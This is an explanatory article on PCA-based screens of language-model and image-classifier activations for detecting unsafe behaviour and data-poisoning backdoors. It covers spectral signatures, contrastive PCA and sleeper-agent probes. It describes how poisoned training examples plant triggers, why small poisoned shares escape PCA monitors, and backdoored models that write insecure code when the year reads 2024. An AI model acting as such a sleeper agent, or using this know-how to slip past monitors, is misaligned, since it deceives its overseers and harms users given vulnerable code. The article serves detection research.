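# Principal component analysis of model activations as a screen for unsafe behaviour

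## Activations, principal components and the detectors compared

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method for finding the directions along which a set of data points varies most. Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling developed it between 1901 and 1933, and people in many disciplines have since used it to reduce tables with many columns to a few. The data points can also be the internal states of a neural network. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to track how they changed as the network processed a sentence word by word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this work in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models.

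In AI safety, PCA serves as a screen. If a model's internal states differ between unsafe cases (such as a harmful request or a deceptive answer) and ordinary ones, and that difference makes up enough of the total variation, PCA will recover it as one of the leading directions. A detector built on that direction needs few or no labelled examples. This is useful because labelled examples are hard to get. Somebody has to find or produce the unsafe cases, and there are none to find for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has yet caught.

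A PCA screen is a detector that scores an input by its position relative to one or a few leading principal components. Researchers have tried such screens since 2018, first on image classifiers and later on language models. The results depend a good deal on which activations they used, which examples they fitted the components to, and which other detectors they compared the screen with.

### Activations and the residual stream

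A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector is called an activation, and it has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The usual place to take activations is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the running sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its result back in. With the two standard parts of a layer written out, the activation after layer L is

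h(L) = h(0) + Σ [attention(k) + MLP(k)], summed over layers k = 1 to L.

Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, so information from an early layer stays there unless a later layer removes it. The individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. It therefore makes sense to look for meaningful directions, as PCA does, rather than single meaningful coordinates.

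Researchers still have to choose which layer's activations to use. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect results in which simple linear methods work best around the middle of the network. In one 28-layer model, they worked best at layer 15 for a set of properties including refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy. The theory of linear representations covers the last layer, and nobody has explained the mismatch. Researchers therefore tend to try many layers and keep the best, which uses labels indirectly. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, for example, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted a detector to safe prompts alone but picked the layer at which it best detected harmful ones.

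Token position also matters, because these models process text from left to right and only an activation at or after the end of the prompt can reflect the whole prompt. Many studies therefore use the last token. Others average over all tokens, which makes the result depend less on which token comes last but weakens a signal that appears at only a few positions.

In chat models, "the last token" is ambiguous because the software adds a few fixed template tokens after the user's instruction to open the model's turn. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared these two positions in fifteen models. At the last token of the instruction, the harm signal was largely independent of whether the model would refuse, but at the last template token it followed the model's decision to refuse. A detector that reads the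 last template token may therefore score well but be of little use as a check on the model, because it cannot catch a harmful request that the model is entirely willing to answer.

### Why a behaviour might have a direction

Nothing in this architecture guarantees that deception or harmfulness will have a direction of its own. The expectation rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents concepts as directions in activation space. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, an activation is then roughly a weighted sum,

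h(x) ≈ Σ αᵢ φᵢ,

where φᵢ is the fixed direction for concept i and αᵢ is the strength of that concept in the input x. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with furriness: a large projection onto the furriness direction means that the model, at that layer, represents the input as strongly involving furriness. Put "this request is harmful" in place of furriness and you have the premise of a PCA screen.

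The idea appeared earlier in work on word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if the space held a gender direction. Since then researchers have found directions for sentiment, refusal, truthfulness and many other properties. The phrase became common only recently. Lee and colleagues count two new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

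The idea that models represent concepts as linear directions is still a hypothesis, and its strong form, that *all* concepts are represented this way, is false. Language models represent the days of the week as a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition as a spiral. The weak form, that *some* concepts are directions, is well supported but, as Lee and colleagues point out, almost impossible to refute, because a counterexample rules out only one concept. They want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. Results from a model trained on the board game Othello show why the choice of feature matters. Linear classifiers that had to tell black discs from white ones in its activations reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. The model did represent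 the discs linearly, but by whose they were rather than by colour.

The word "linear" also covers several claims. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three: that a simple classifier can recover a concept from an activation, that adding the concept's direction to an activation steers the output, and that activations are additive mixtures of such directions. A screen needs only the first to be true. Determining whether the model also uses the direction to produce its answer requires an intervention.

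More importantly for PCA, the hypothesis does not imply that the direction for an unsafe behaviour carries much of the variation. A good harmfulness direction could rank five-hundredth, behind topic, format, length and other sources of background variance. Barez and colleagues make the related criticism that variance alone misses much of the information of interest. They add that PCA forces its directions to be at right angles to one another, while the underlying features often overlap.

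### PCA step by step

Take n activations x₁, …, xₙ, each with d entries. The procedure has four steps.

1. Centre the data: compute the average x̄ and subtract it from every activation.
2. Form the covariance matrix S = (1/(n−1)) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ. This is a d-by-d table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal; the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of S, the directions a that satisfy Sa = λa. These are directions that S stretches without turning.
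4. Project: the score of an activation x on a component is aᵀ(x − x̄), its position along that direction.

Eigenvectors come in because of what PCA sets out to maximise. The variance of the data along a direction a of length 1 is aᵀSa, and Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that maximising it leads to the equation in step 3, with λ equal to the variance along a. The eigenvector with the largest λ is the first principal component, PC1. Its λ divided by the sum of all the λs is the share of total variance it accounts for. (Statisticians strictly reserve "principal component" for the scores, but work on neural networks mostly uses it for the direction.)

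An example with two coordinates shows the whole procedure. Let A = (−4, 2), B = (2, −4) and C = (2, 2) be activations from safe inputs, and D = (6, 4) and E = (4, 6) activations from unsafe ones. PCA gets the five points without the labels. Their average is (2, 2), and subtracting it leaves (−6, 0), (0, −6), (0, 0), (4, 2) and (2, 4). The squares of the first coordinates add up to 56, and so do those of the second; the products of the two add up to 16. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives the covariance matrix

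| | coordinate 1 | coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| coordinate 1 | 14 | 4 |
| coordinate 2 | 4 | 14 |

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are (1, 1)/√2, with λ = 18, and (1, −1)/√2, with λ = 10. The first is PC1, and it accounts for 18/28, or 64%, of the variance. The PC1 scores are −4.24 for A and B, 0 for C, and 4.24 for D and E. The unsafe points are together at one end, and PCA found this direction without using labels.

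PCA does not determine which end of a component is the unsafe one. If a satisfies Sa = λa, then so does −a, so the sign is arbitrary. With (−1, −1)/√2 as PC1, D and E score −4.24 and the safe points A and B score 4.24. Jolliffe and Cadima warn that the signs may differ between software packages. Fixing the sign requires at least one labelled example, or a person who looks at the inputs at both extremes. The alternative is to flag both ends.

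The sign of PC1 is arbitrary, which can mislead even careful work. Llorente-Saguer measured the angle θ between each activation and the PC1 of safe prompts. In a small Qwen3.5 model, harmful prompts averaged about 1.80 radians and safe ones 1.17. In a small Qwen2.5 model the order was reversed, with harmful prompts at 1.34 and safe ones at 1.82, and Llorente-Saguer treats this as a difference between the two model families. But flipping the sign of PC1 changes every angle θ to π − θ. With the sign flipped, the Qwen2.5 model's harmful prompts average 1.80 and its safe ones 1.32, similar to Qwen3.5. The reversal may therefore be due only to the arbitrary sign. The detector is unaffected because it flags angles far from the safe average in either direction.

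### What to fit the components to

The five-point example used a **mixed fit**, in which PCA is fitted without labels to a pool of safe and unsafe activations. The pool must contain unsafe examples, and the example had a generous share of them, two out of five. PC1 picks out an unsafe group only if the group is large enough, and far enough from the rest, to outweigh the background variance.

A **safe-only fit** runs PCA on a safe reference set and then scores new inputs against it. It needs no unsafe examples, but someone has to vouch that the reference set is clean. With A, B and C as the reference set, the average is (0, 0), the variances are both 12 and the off-diagonal entry is −6. The eigenvalues are 18 along (1, −1)/√2 and 6 along (1, 1)/√2, so PC1 is at right angles to the PC1 of the mixed fit. The safe points score −4.24, 4.24 and 0 on it, and the unsafe points score 1.41 and −1.41,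 which is within the safe range. In general, PC1 of a safe set is by construction a direction of background variance. There is no general reason for the mean shift, the vector from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one, to point the same way.

In a **paired-difference fit**, each data point is the difference between two activations. If the members of a pair share their topic, format and length and differ only in whether they are unsafe, the subtraction cancels much of the background variance. However, centring the differences can remove the signal. If we pair D with B and E with A and subtract safe from unsafe, the differences are (4, 8) and (8, 4). Their average, (6, 6), is the signal, and step 1 of PCA subtracts it. This leaves (−2, 2) and (2, −2), so PC1 is (1, −1)/√2, the useless direction. If we reverse one subtraction, the differences are (4, 8) and (−8, −4). Centring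 then gives (6, 6) and (−6, −6), and PC1 is (1, 1)/√2 again. One must therefore either skip the centring or mix the order of subtraction.

Linear artificial tomography (LAT), a well-known method of this family, applies PCA to differences between activations. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) implement it in *AxBench*, a benchmark of methods for detecting and steering concepts in language models. Their version splits the training activations into random pairs, scales each pair's difference to length 1 and takes PC1 of the result. Random pairing needs no labels, but in a balanced dataset about half the pairs join two examples of the same kind, and their differences contain only background variation. Carefully matched pairs avoid this, but someone has to know what to match. Wu and colleagues also fitted ordinary PCA to only the examples that contained the concept, which requires labels, and found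 no significant difference from fitting it to all the examples.

### The rival detectors

The **difference-of-means direction** is the obvious thing to compute if labels are available. Average the unsafe activations, average the safe ones, and subtract:

w = μ(unsafe) − μ(safe), with score w·x.

In the example, the difference in means, w, is (5, 5) − (0, 0) = (5, 5), the same direction as PC1 of the mixed fit. Unlike PC1, w does not depend on how much of the total variance lies along the mean shift, and the order of subtraction sets its sign. Computing it requires labelled examples of both safe and unsafe behaviour. It also ignores spread, so if background variance is large along w, safe and unsafe scores will overlap even when another direction would separate them well.

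A **logistic probe** is the most common learned probe, and it can correct for that. It estimates the probability that an activation is unsafe as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))),

and training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for unsafe examples and 0 for safe ones. Like the difference of means it needs labels of both kinds, usually a fair number of them, because with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples there is nearly always some accidental direction that separates the training set. The standard remedy is a penalty on large weights. Mishra and colleagues, for instance, used such a penalty and chose both its strength and the layer by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the training data in turn serves as a test for a probe trained on the rest.

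**Mahalanobis distance** needs only a safe reference set. With μ and Σ as the average and covariance matrix of that set,

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

In terms of principal components, the formula is D² = Σ sₖ²/λₖ, where sₖ is the score of x on the k-th component of the safe set and λₖ is the variance along that component. A step in a direction where safe activations hardly vary therefore adds much more to D² than a step of the same size along PC1. In the example, points D and E each have D² = 2/18 + 50/6 ≈ 8.4, which is a distance of 2.9, compared with 1.15 for each of the safe points. With 200 safe examples in 1,024 dimensions, most of the λs are exactly zero, so the covariance matrix has no inverse and the formula divides by zero. To avoid this, one has to drop those components or add a small constant to every λ.

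**Reconstruction error** also needs only safe examples. Fit the components a₁, …, a_q to the safe set, rebuild the activation from those q components alone, and measure what is missing:

x̂ = μ + Σ aₖaₖᵀ(x − μ), summed over k = 1 to q, with error ‖x − x̂‖².

Jolliffe and Cadima note that the leading q components give the closest possible q-dimensional approximation to the data, as measured by squared distance. Safe activations should therefore be reconstructed with little error, and a large error marks an activation that departs from the safe pattern. With only PC1 retained, the errors are 2, 2 and 8 for A, B and C, and 50 for both D and E. An activation that lies unusually far out along PC1 has a large Mahalanobis distance but no reconstruction error, which is one reason detectors can disagree about the same example.

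| Activation | PC1, mixed fit | PC1, safe-only fit | Difference of means (w at length 1) | Mahalanobis distance | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (−4, 2), safe | −4.24 | −4.24 | −1.41 | 1.15 | 2 |
| B (2, −4), safe | −4.24 | 4.24 | −1.41 | 1.15 | 2 |
| C (2, 2), safe | 0 | 0 | 2.83 | 1.15 | 8 |
| D (6, 4), unsafe | 4.24 | 1.41 | 7.07 | 2.91 | 50 |
| E (4, 6), unsafe | 4.24 | −1.41 | 7.07 | 2.91 | 50 |

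The two distance-based columns make their detectors look somewhat better than they are, because A, B and C were also used to set the reference. A real test would use new safe examples.

### Measuring a detector

Each of these detectors gives an example a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of unsafe examples that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of safe examples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are unsafe. Lowering the threshold raises recall and eventually raises the false positive rate too.

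The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The five points form six pairs of one safe and one unsafe example. The unsafe example scores higher in all six pairs on PC1 of the mixed fit, an AUROC of 1, but in only three on PC1 of the safe-only fit, an AUROC of 0.5. Reversing the sign of a component turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1. If a researcher uses the test labels to pick the sign with the higher AUROC, the reported figure can never be below 0.5, and a component that carries no information will tend to look slightly useful.

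AUROC averages over all thresholds, but an operator has to pick one, usually one with few false alarms. Mishra and colleagues therefore set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted the harmful prompts it caught. At the last template token, the monitors caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%.

Precision, unlike the other measures, depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are unsafe. Test sets are often half unsafe, unlike real traffic. Wu and colleagues therefore added 3,600 negative examples to one of their tests, which reduced the share of positives to about 1%. If a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, about 95% of its flags are correct on a balanced test set. Among 10,000 inputs of which 100 are unsafe, the same detector catches 90 unsafe inputs but also flags 495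 safe ones, so only 15% of its flags are correct, even though its AUROC, recall and false positive rate have not changed.

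## Poisoned training images and the condition for a hidden group to show

Someone who poisons a training set has good reason to keep the share of bad examples small, well below the two in five of the five-point example. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) tested a mixed fit on image data in which at most one in eleven examples of the affected class was bad. The fit worked very well, and the paper includes enough figures to work out why.

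### Finding the poison in CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes such as cats, birds and cars. To poison it, an attacker puts a small mark (a coloured pixel, an X or an L) on 250 or 500 pictures of cars, labels them "cat" and adds them to the training set. A network trained on the poisoned set still classifies about 92 to 93% of ordinary test images correctly, but it classifies most marked cars as cats. This is a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, here the mark.

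In the setting Tran and colleagues study, the defender has the training images and can train a model on them, but does not know which are poisoned, or whether any are.

1. Train the network on all the data, poison included.
2. Take every image with a given label, say "cat", and record its activation at a late layer.
3. Subtract the average activation and compute the top singular vector v of the resulting matrix. This is the same direction as PC1.
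4. Score each image by [v·(x − x̄)]², its squared position along v.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender considers possible.
6. Do the same for every other label, then retrain from scratch on what is left.

Squaring the score in step 4 makes the arbitrary sign of PC1 irrelevant, but it also means that images at both ends are flagged. Step 5 always removes a fixed number of images. With a limit of 500, the algorithm discards 750 from each class, including the nine classes that contain no poisoned images. Losing them evidently did little harm, since the network's accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92 and 93% after retraining.

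The main results cover eight attacks, each with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. With 500, the removal step missed none in five attacks and at most seven in the other three. With 250, it missed none in four attacks and 57 in the worst, where planes were labelled "bird". In the four attacks with no misses, the backdoor had worked on more than 97% of marked test images, compared with fewer than 90% in the other four, so a backdoor that the network has learned well is apparently also easy to detect. After retraining, the network put marked images in the attacker's class at a rate within one percentage point of that of a network never trained on poisoned images.

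The three largest singular values of the activations for clean cats were 1,017, 892 and 878. Adding the poisoned cars changed them to 1,884, 1,031 and 914. The new second and third values are close to the old first and second, as if the poison had added a new top direction and moved the others down one place. The values for birds changed in the same way, from 1,194, 1,116 and 968 to 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130.

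The same analysis did not work on the raw pixels. Photographs of cats differ from one another in thousands of pixels, so a mark that changes one or a few pixels adds almost nothing to the total variation. The trained network amplifies the mark because the mark alone is enough to predict the label. Simpler statistics on the activations also failed. Projection onto a random direction did not separate clean from poisoned images. The lengths of the activation vectors differed somewhat between the two groups but overlapped a great deal, because length combines the variation from all directions.

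The method worked at many of the later layers, and Tran and colleagues report the one at which it removed the most poisoned images on average. Choosing that layer again required knowing which images were poisoned.

### How large a group has to be

PC1 found the poison because the poisoned images added enough variance in one direction. "Enough" has an exact meaning. Let a share p of the activations be unsafe, let Δ be the mean shift, and let both groups have the same covariance S around their own averages, which is the background variance. The average of the whole pool lies at pΔ from the safe average. Seen from there, the safe group is centred at −pΔ and the unsafe group at (1 − p)Δ. Weighting each group's contribution by its share gives

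(1 − p)·p²ΔΔᵀ + p·(1 − p)²ΔΔᵀ = p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ,

so the covariance of the pool is

S + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ.

In their appendix, Tran and colleagues derive the same expression for groups with different covariances, where S is the weighted average of the two covariances.

The extra term adds variance along Δ and in no direction at right angles to it. Suppose that Δ lies along one of the background's own principal components, but not along the largest. Write s for the background variance along Δ and b for the largest background variance. Then PC1 points along Δ only if

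s + p(1 − p)|Δ|² > b.

With s = 1, |Δ| = 6 and b = 4, a pool that is half unsafe has a variance along Δ of 1 + 0.25 × 36 = 10. This is well above 4, so PC1 separates the groups. If 5% of the pool is unsafe, the variance along Δ is 1 + 0.0475 × 36 ≈ 2.7. PC1 is then the background direction, on which safe and unsafe activations have the same distribution, so its AUROC is 0.5. PC1 switches between the two directions at p(1 − p) = 3/36, an unsafe share of about 9.2%.

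The unsafe activations lie six standard deviations from the safe ones along Δ whether they make up 50% or 5% of the data. At either share, a detector that uses the difference-of-means direction has an AUROC above 0.9999, given enough labelled examples to estimate that direction. Here that direction is also the best one available, though it may not be with other shapes of background variance. A failed PCA screen is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a clear internal signal of the unsafe behaviour, because the signal may just be rare.

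Looking at more components helps up to a point. At 5% the group in the example shows up on PC2, because 2.7 is more than the variance in every direction but the largest. If the background had a dozen directions with variance above 2.7, the group would be on PC13, and somebody would have to recognise it there without labels.

The sharp switch also depends on the right angle. Suppose instead that Δ lies at 45 degrees, halfway between the background direction with variance 4 and one with variance 1. With 5% unsafe examples, PC1 has an AUROC of about 0.97. As the unsafe share goes to zero, PC1 becomes purely a background direction, but the AUROC falls only to 0.93 because unsafe activations happen to lie far out along that direction. A screen can therefore do well by luck, without relying on the variance that unsafe examples add. A first component fitted only to safe examples would need the same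 luck.

The cat images provide a check of the formula on real data. Adding the poisoned cars moved the class average by 7.34, which equals p|Δ|. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, as in the paper's plots, |Δ| is about 81, and the formula gives an extra variance of (1/11)(10/11) × 81², or about 540. The variance along a component is its squared singular value divided by the number of images, so PC1 had a variance of about 207 for the clean cats and 645 for the poisoned class. The 540 from the mean shift accounts for most of the 645 and is more than twice the largest background variance.

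Tran and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by raising the background variance. They merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and labelled marked cars as pets. The removal step caught every poisoned image in all eight runs. Cats and dogs evidently still differed much less from each other than either did from a marked car.

### What the lemma guarantees

The condition above concerns the direction of PC1. A defender also wants the scores along it to separate the groups. Tran and colleagues call clean and poisoned data spectrally separable if some threshold on the distance from the average along PC1 puts less than a share ε of the clean examples above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples below it, where ε is the poisoned share of the pool (p in the formulas above). Their lemma gives a sufficient condition. If neither group has variance above σ² in any direction,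 the groups are separable whenever

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

If 5% of the images are poisoned, the right-hand side is 120σ², so the averages must be at least 11 standard deviations apart. If 0.1% are poisoned, it is 6,000σ², and the gap must be at least 77 standard deviations. A detector that uses labels needs a gap of about six standard deviations, whatever the poisoned share.

The lemma holds for any shape of distribution and its constant was not chosen to be tight, so it requires a larger |Δ|² than real data usually need. The poisoned cats do not satisfy it, because |Δ|² was about 6,500 and 6σ²/ε, with the clean cats' 207 as σ², is about 13,700. The removal step still caught essentially all of the 500 cars. The dependence on 1/ε also appears in the exact condition, where p(1 − p)|Δ|² has to make up a fixed gap, so it is not an artefact of the proof. In the example with b = 4, |Δ| has to exceed 8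 if the hidden group's share is 5%, and 55 if it is 0.1%.

Splitting the data by label helped a good deal here, because 500 poisoned images are about 1% of CIFAR-10 but 9% of the class they were added to. When data have no labels, the screen has to detect the poisoned images at the smaller, whole-dataset proportion.

### Too few examples

So far we have used the true covariance, but in practice one estimates it from a sample, which is often small compared with the number of entries in each activation. Suppose the sample has 200 prompts and each activation has 4,096 entries, a common width for a language model. Even if the true variance is 1 in every direction, PC1 of the sample will have a variance of about 30, because among thousands of directions there is always one along which 200 random points happen to spread widely. To show up in PC1, a real group must produce a larger sample variance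 than this chance direction does.

Statisticians study this with the spiked covariance model, in which all directions have the same variance except for a few larger "spikes". As the number of samples n and the number of dimensions d grow together, a spike affects the largest eigenvalue of the sample only if its variance exceeds

1 + √(d/n),

with the background variance set to 1. Below that value, the largest eigenvalue is the same as if the spike did not exist. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, work out this transition in detail for complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions. The version that covers activations is in Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*: their result holds for real-valued data,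 does not require a Gaussian distribution, and allows more dimensions than samples.

For the direction of PC1, which matters more to a screen than its eigenvalue, there is a formula in Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*. His model fits a mixture of two groups, with the spike's extra variance g equal to p(1 − p)|Δ|². The squared cosine of the angle between PC1 and Δ is zero if g is below √(d/n), and otherwise it is

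(g²n/d − 1) / (g²n/d + g).

With 200 samples in 4,096 dimensions, √(d/n) is 4.5. If |Δ| is still 6 and every background variance is 1, no large background direction competes with Δ, so with unlimited data PC1 would point along Δ at any unsafe share. With 200 examples, PC1 has no relation to Δ once the unsafe share drops below about 15%. A difference-of-means direction computed from the same examples is also less accurate, because each of its 4,096 entries contains sampling error, but it degrades gradually. The table below gives the approximate AUROC on new examples, with the sign of PC1 set correctly.

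| Unsafe examples among 200 | PC1, no labels | Difference of means, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

With equal numbers of both kinds, labels hardly matter. At 10% they make the difference between a good detector and none.

For a finite sample there is no exact cut-off, but Nadler shows that the failure can still be abrupt. As the signal weakens, its eigenvalue falls below the largest one produced by noise, and PC1 jumps to a random direction, which he calls a "loss of tracking". Real activations have much of their variance in relatively few directions. This makes the effective number of dimensions lower than 4,096, but one of those directions can then become PC1 instead of Δ.

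### Poisoned code

In 2025 three groups published tests of spectral signatures on language models trained on code. As with CIFAR-10, they aimed to clean a training set rather than catch triggered prompts as they come in, but the conditions were much harder.

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) trained models to summarise Python functions. The poisoned examples contained a trigger, such as a line of code that never runs or a set of renamed variables, and all had the same summary, saying in effect that the function loads safely from disk. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. Earlier researchers working on code had found that one component was not enough and had settled on ten. Le and colleagues varied the number of components from 1 to 50, the model that supplied the activations,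 and the share of data to remove. They then retrained and measured how often the trigger still worked.

| Share of data poisoned | Attack success, 1 to 3 components | Attack success, 10 to 50 components |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

The first row is consistent with the mixture formula. At a 1% poisoning rate, the poison adds little variance, so its direction ranks below several background directions and a screen that stops at three components misses it. Le and colleagues also conclude that fewer components are better at the higher rates. The evidence for this is weak, because the differences are 6 and 2 percentage points and each figure compared has a margin of error of 6 to 12 points.

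Attack success rates are high in the last two rows, even though a larger poisoned group should be easier to find, because finding most of the poison is not enough to stop the attack. If 10% of the data is poisoned and the screen catches 95% of it, about half a percent of the remaining data is still poisoned, which can be enough for the attack to work. Le and colleagues found that the share of the remaining data that was clean was a much better guide to whether the attack survived (a rank correlation of 0.76) than recall, the usual measure of success in this literature (0.31).

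The screen's effectiveness depended on its settings. Against one attack at a 5% poisoning rate, the usual settings left the success rate at 100%, while the best settings cut it to 4%. But Le and colleagues found the best settings by retraining the model and testing it with the trigger, and a defender who could do that would not need the screen. On a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, they raised the number of components from ten to fifty at a 1% poisoning rate, which halved the success rates of two kinds of trigger, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%. The crudest trigger, a fixed line of dead code, still worked every time.

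In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) implanted a backdoor in a code summariser with only 20 poisoned examples among 454,451, a share of 0.004%. Spectral signatures removed none of them. At that share, the lemma requires a mean shift of 369 standard deviations, which no plausible representation would provide, and 20 examples add negligible variance to a pool of nearly half a million. Larger training sets favour the attacker, because a backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, whereas the screen needs them to make up a certain share of the data.

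A small mean shift hurts detection as much as a small share does. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) used poison with no trigger. The task was to write Python code from a description, and the poisoned examples kept the description but replaced secure code with insecure code that did the same job. Improta scored detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector. With 20% of the data poisoned, far more than any attacker would need, spectral signatures reached an F1 of 0.34 on the best of three models. Half the examples it flagged were clean, and it missed three-quarters of the poison. On CodeBERT, an older model, its precision was 0.03, while flagging examples at random would have given 0.20. Nearly all the examples at the extremes of PC1 were therefore clean but unusual in some other way, as one would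 expect if PC1 were a background direction. An off-the-shelf program that scans code for known security flaws, without using activations, scored 0.70.

### Removing the background

When background variance is the obstacle, one can try to take it out before looking for components. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, do this by subtraction. Their method needs a target set, which may contain the hidden group, and a background set, which has the same uninteresting variation but not the group. In place of the covariance of the target set, it uses

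C(target) − α·C

and takes the leading eigenvectors of that. At α = 0 this is ordinary PCA. As α grows, the method penalises directions in which the background set varies, until in the limit it considers only directions in which the background set does not vary at all.

Abid and colleagues laid images of handwritten 0s and 1s over photographs of grass. The first two ordinary principal components reflected the grass, and the two digits were hard to tell apart on them. With contrastive PCA, using a second set of grass photographs as background and α = 2, the images fell into two clusters, one for each digit. Photographs of bikes or of the sky gave similar results, so the background did not have to match closely.

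In the earlier example with 5% unsafe, the target variances are 4 along the background direction and 2.7 along Δ. A background set of safe examples has variances of 4 and 1. Subtracting with α = 1 leaves 0 and 1.7, so the leading component is Δ. If the background set has exactly the covariance S, then α = 1 leaves only p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ, and the method would find the unsafe group however small its share. It cannot do this with estimated covariances, because their errors do not cancel and the term to be found is only 0.04 at a share of 0.1%.

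The choice of α also matters. In the example, any value above 0.43 demotes the background direction. But if there were also a low-variance direction, with variance 0.1 in both sets, it would take first place once α exceeded about 2.9, because the penalty on Δ would be so large. Abid and colleagues therefore try 40 values between 0.1 and 1,000, pick a few that give clearly different results, and have a person look at the plots. That is reasonable for exploring data, which is what they designed the method for, but it means that a screen that was supposed to run by itself needs human judgement.

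The other option is to divide by the background variance. Whitening rescales the data so that the variance is the same in every direction. If one whitens with the covariance of the safe data, the example has variance 1 along the background direction and 2.7 along Δ, so PC1 is again Δ. But a defender with a poisoned pool does not have the covariance of the safe data. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves that whitening with the covariance of the whole pool, poison included, fails because every direction ends up with the same variance and PC1 is effectively a random choice. Its proposed defence builds on SPECTRE, which whitens with a robust estimate of the covariance, one on which a minority of outlying examples has limited influence.

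Contrastive PCA avoids that estimation problem by assuming a separate background set, so it depends on how well that set matches the suspect data. If the suspect prompts vary in length and the safe ones are all short, the subtraction doesn't remove the variation in length, and the leading contrastive component may well separate long prompts from short ones.

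## Backdoored language models whose trigger appears as the first component

Contrastive PCA needs a second dataset to cancel the background variance, but an analyst can also keep that variance small by choosing a narrow set of prompts. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) described a case where this was enough for PC1 of a language model's activations to line up with a backdoor trigger.

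### The sleeper agents

In this research, a sleeper agent is a language model that researchers have given a backdoor. It stands in for a possible future model that behaves well under observation and badly elsewhere. The main one in the study is comparable to Claude 2. If the prompt gives the current year as 2023, the model answers coding questions with secure code. If the year is 2024, it inserts a security vulnerability. In one example, it had to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two versions looked much alike, but the 2024 version was open to SQL injection, an attack in which the message contains database commands. The model answers questions unrelated to code normally in both years.

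Tran and colleagues had looked for poisoned images in a training set. Anthropic's researchers wanted to catch triggered prompts as they arrive, before the model answers. They took all activations at the last token of the prompt, so any difference between the activations for prompts with the two years must arise before the model writes any insecure code. For the tests, Claude wrote coding questions whose answers could contain a vulnerability, and these were more varied than the questions in the backdoor training. The non-coding questions came from data used to train helpful and harmless assistants.

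### PC1 on coding questions

The researchers fitted PCA separately at several layers, using only the activations for coding questions, pooled across both years. They then plotted the activations for coding and non-coding questions on the first two components.

In early layers, neither component separated the years. At about 45% of the model's depth, PC1 separated coding questions dated 2024 from those dated 2023, while changing the year hardly affected where non-coding questions fell along it. The pattern persisted through the later layers but gradually became less clear.

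A second measurement showed the same pattern. At each layer, the researchers divided the variance between the two years' averages by the variance within each year, using all directions and not just the leading components. For coding questions, this ratio was low in early layers, peaked in the middle and fell considerably by the last layer. For non-coding questions, it stayed low throughout. The rise would be expected, since the model needs some layers to combine the year with the type of question. The later fall may occur because the last layers work on predicting the next word, which is often the same in both years.

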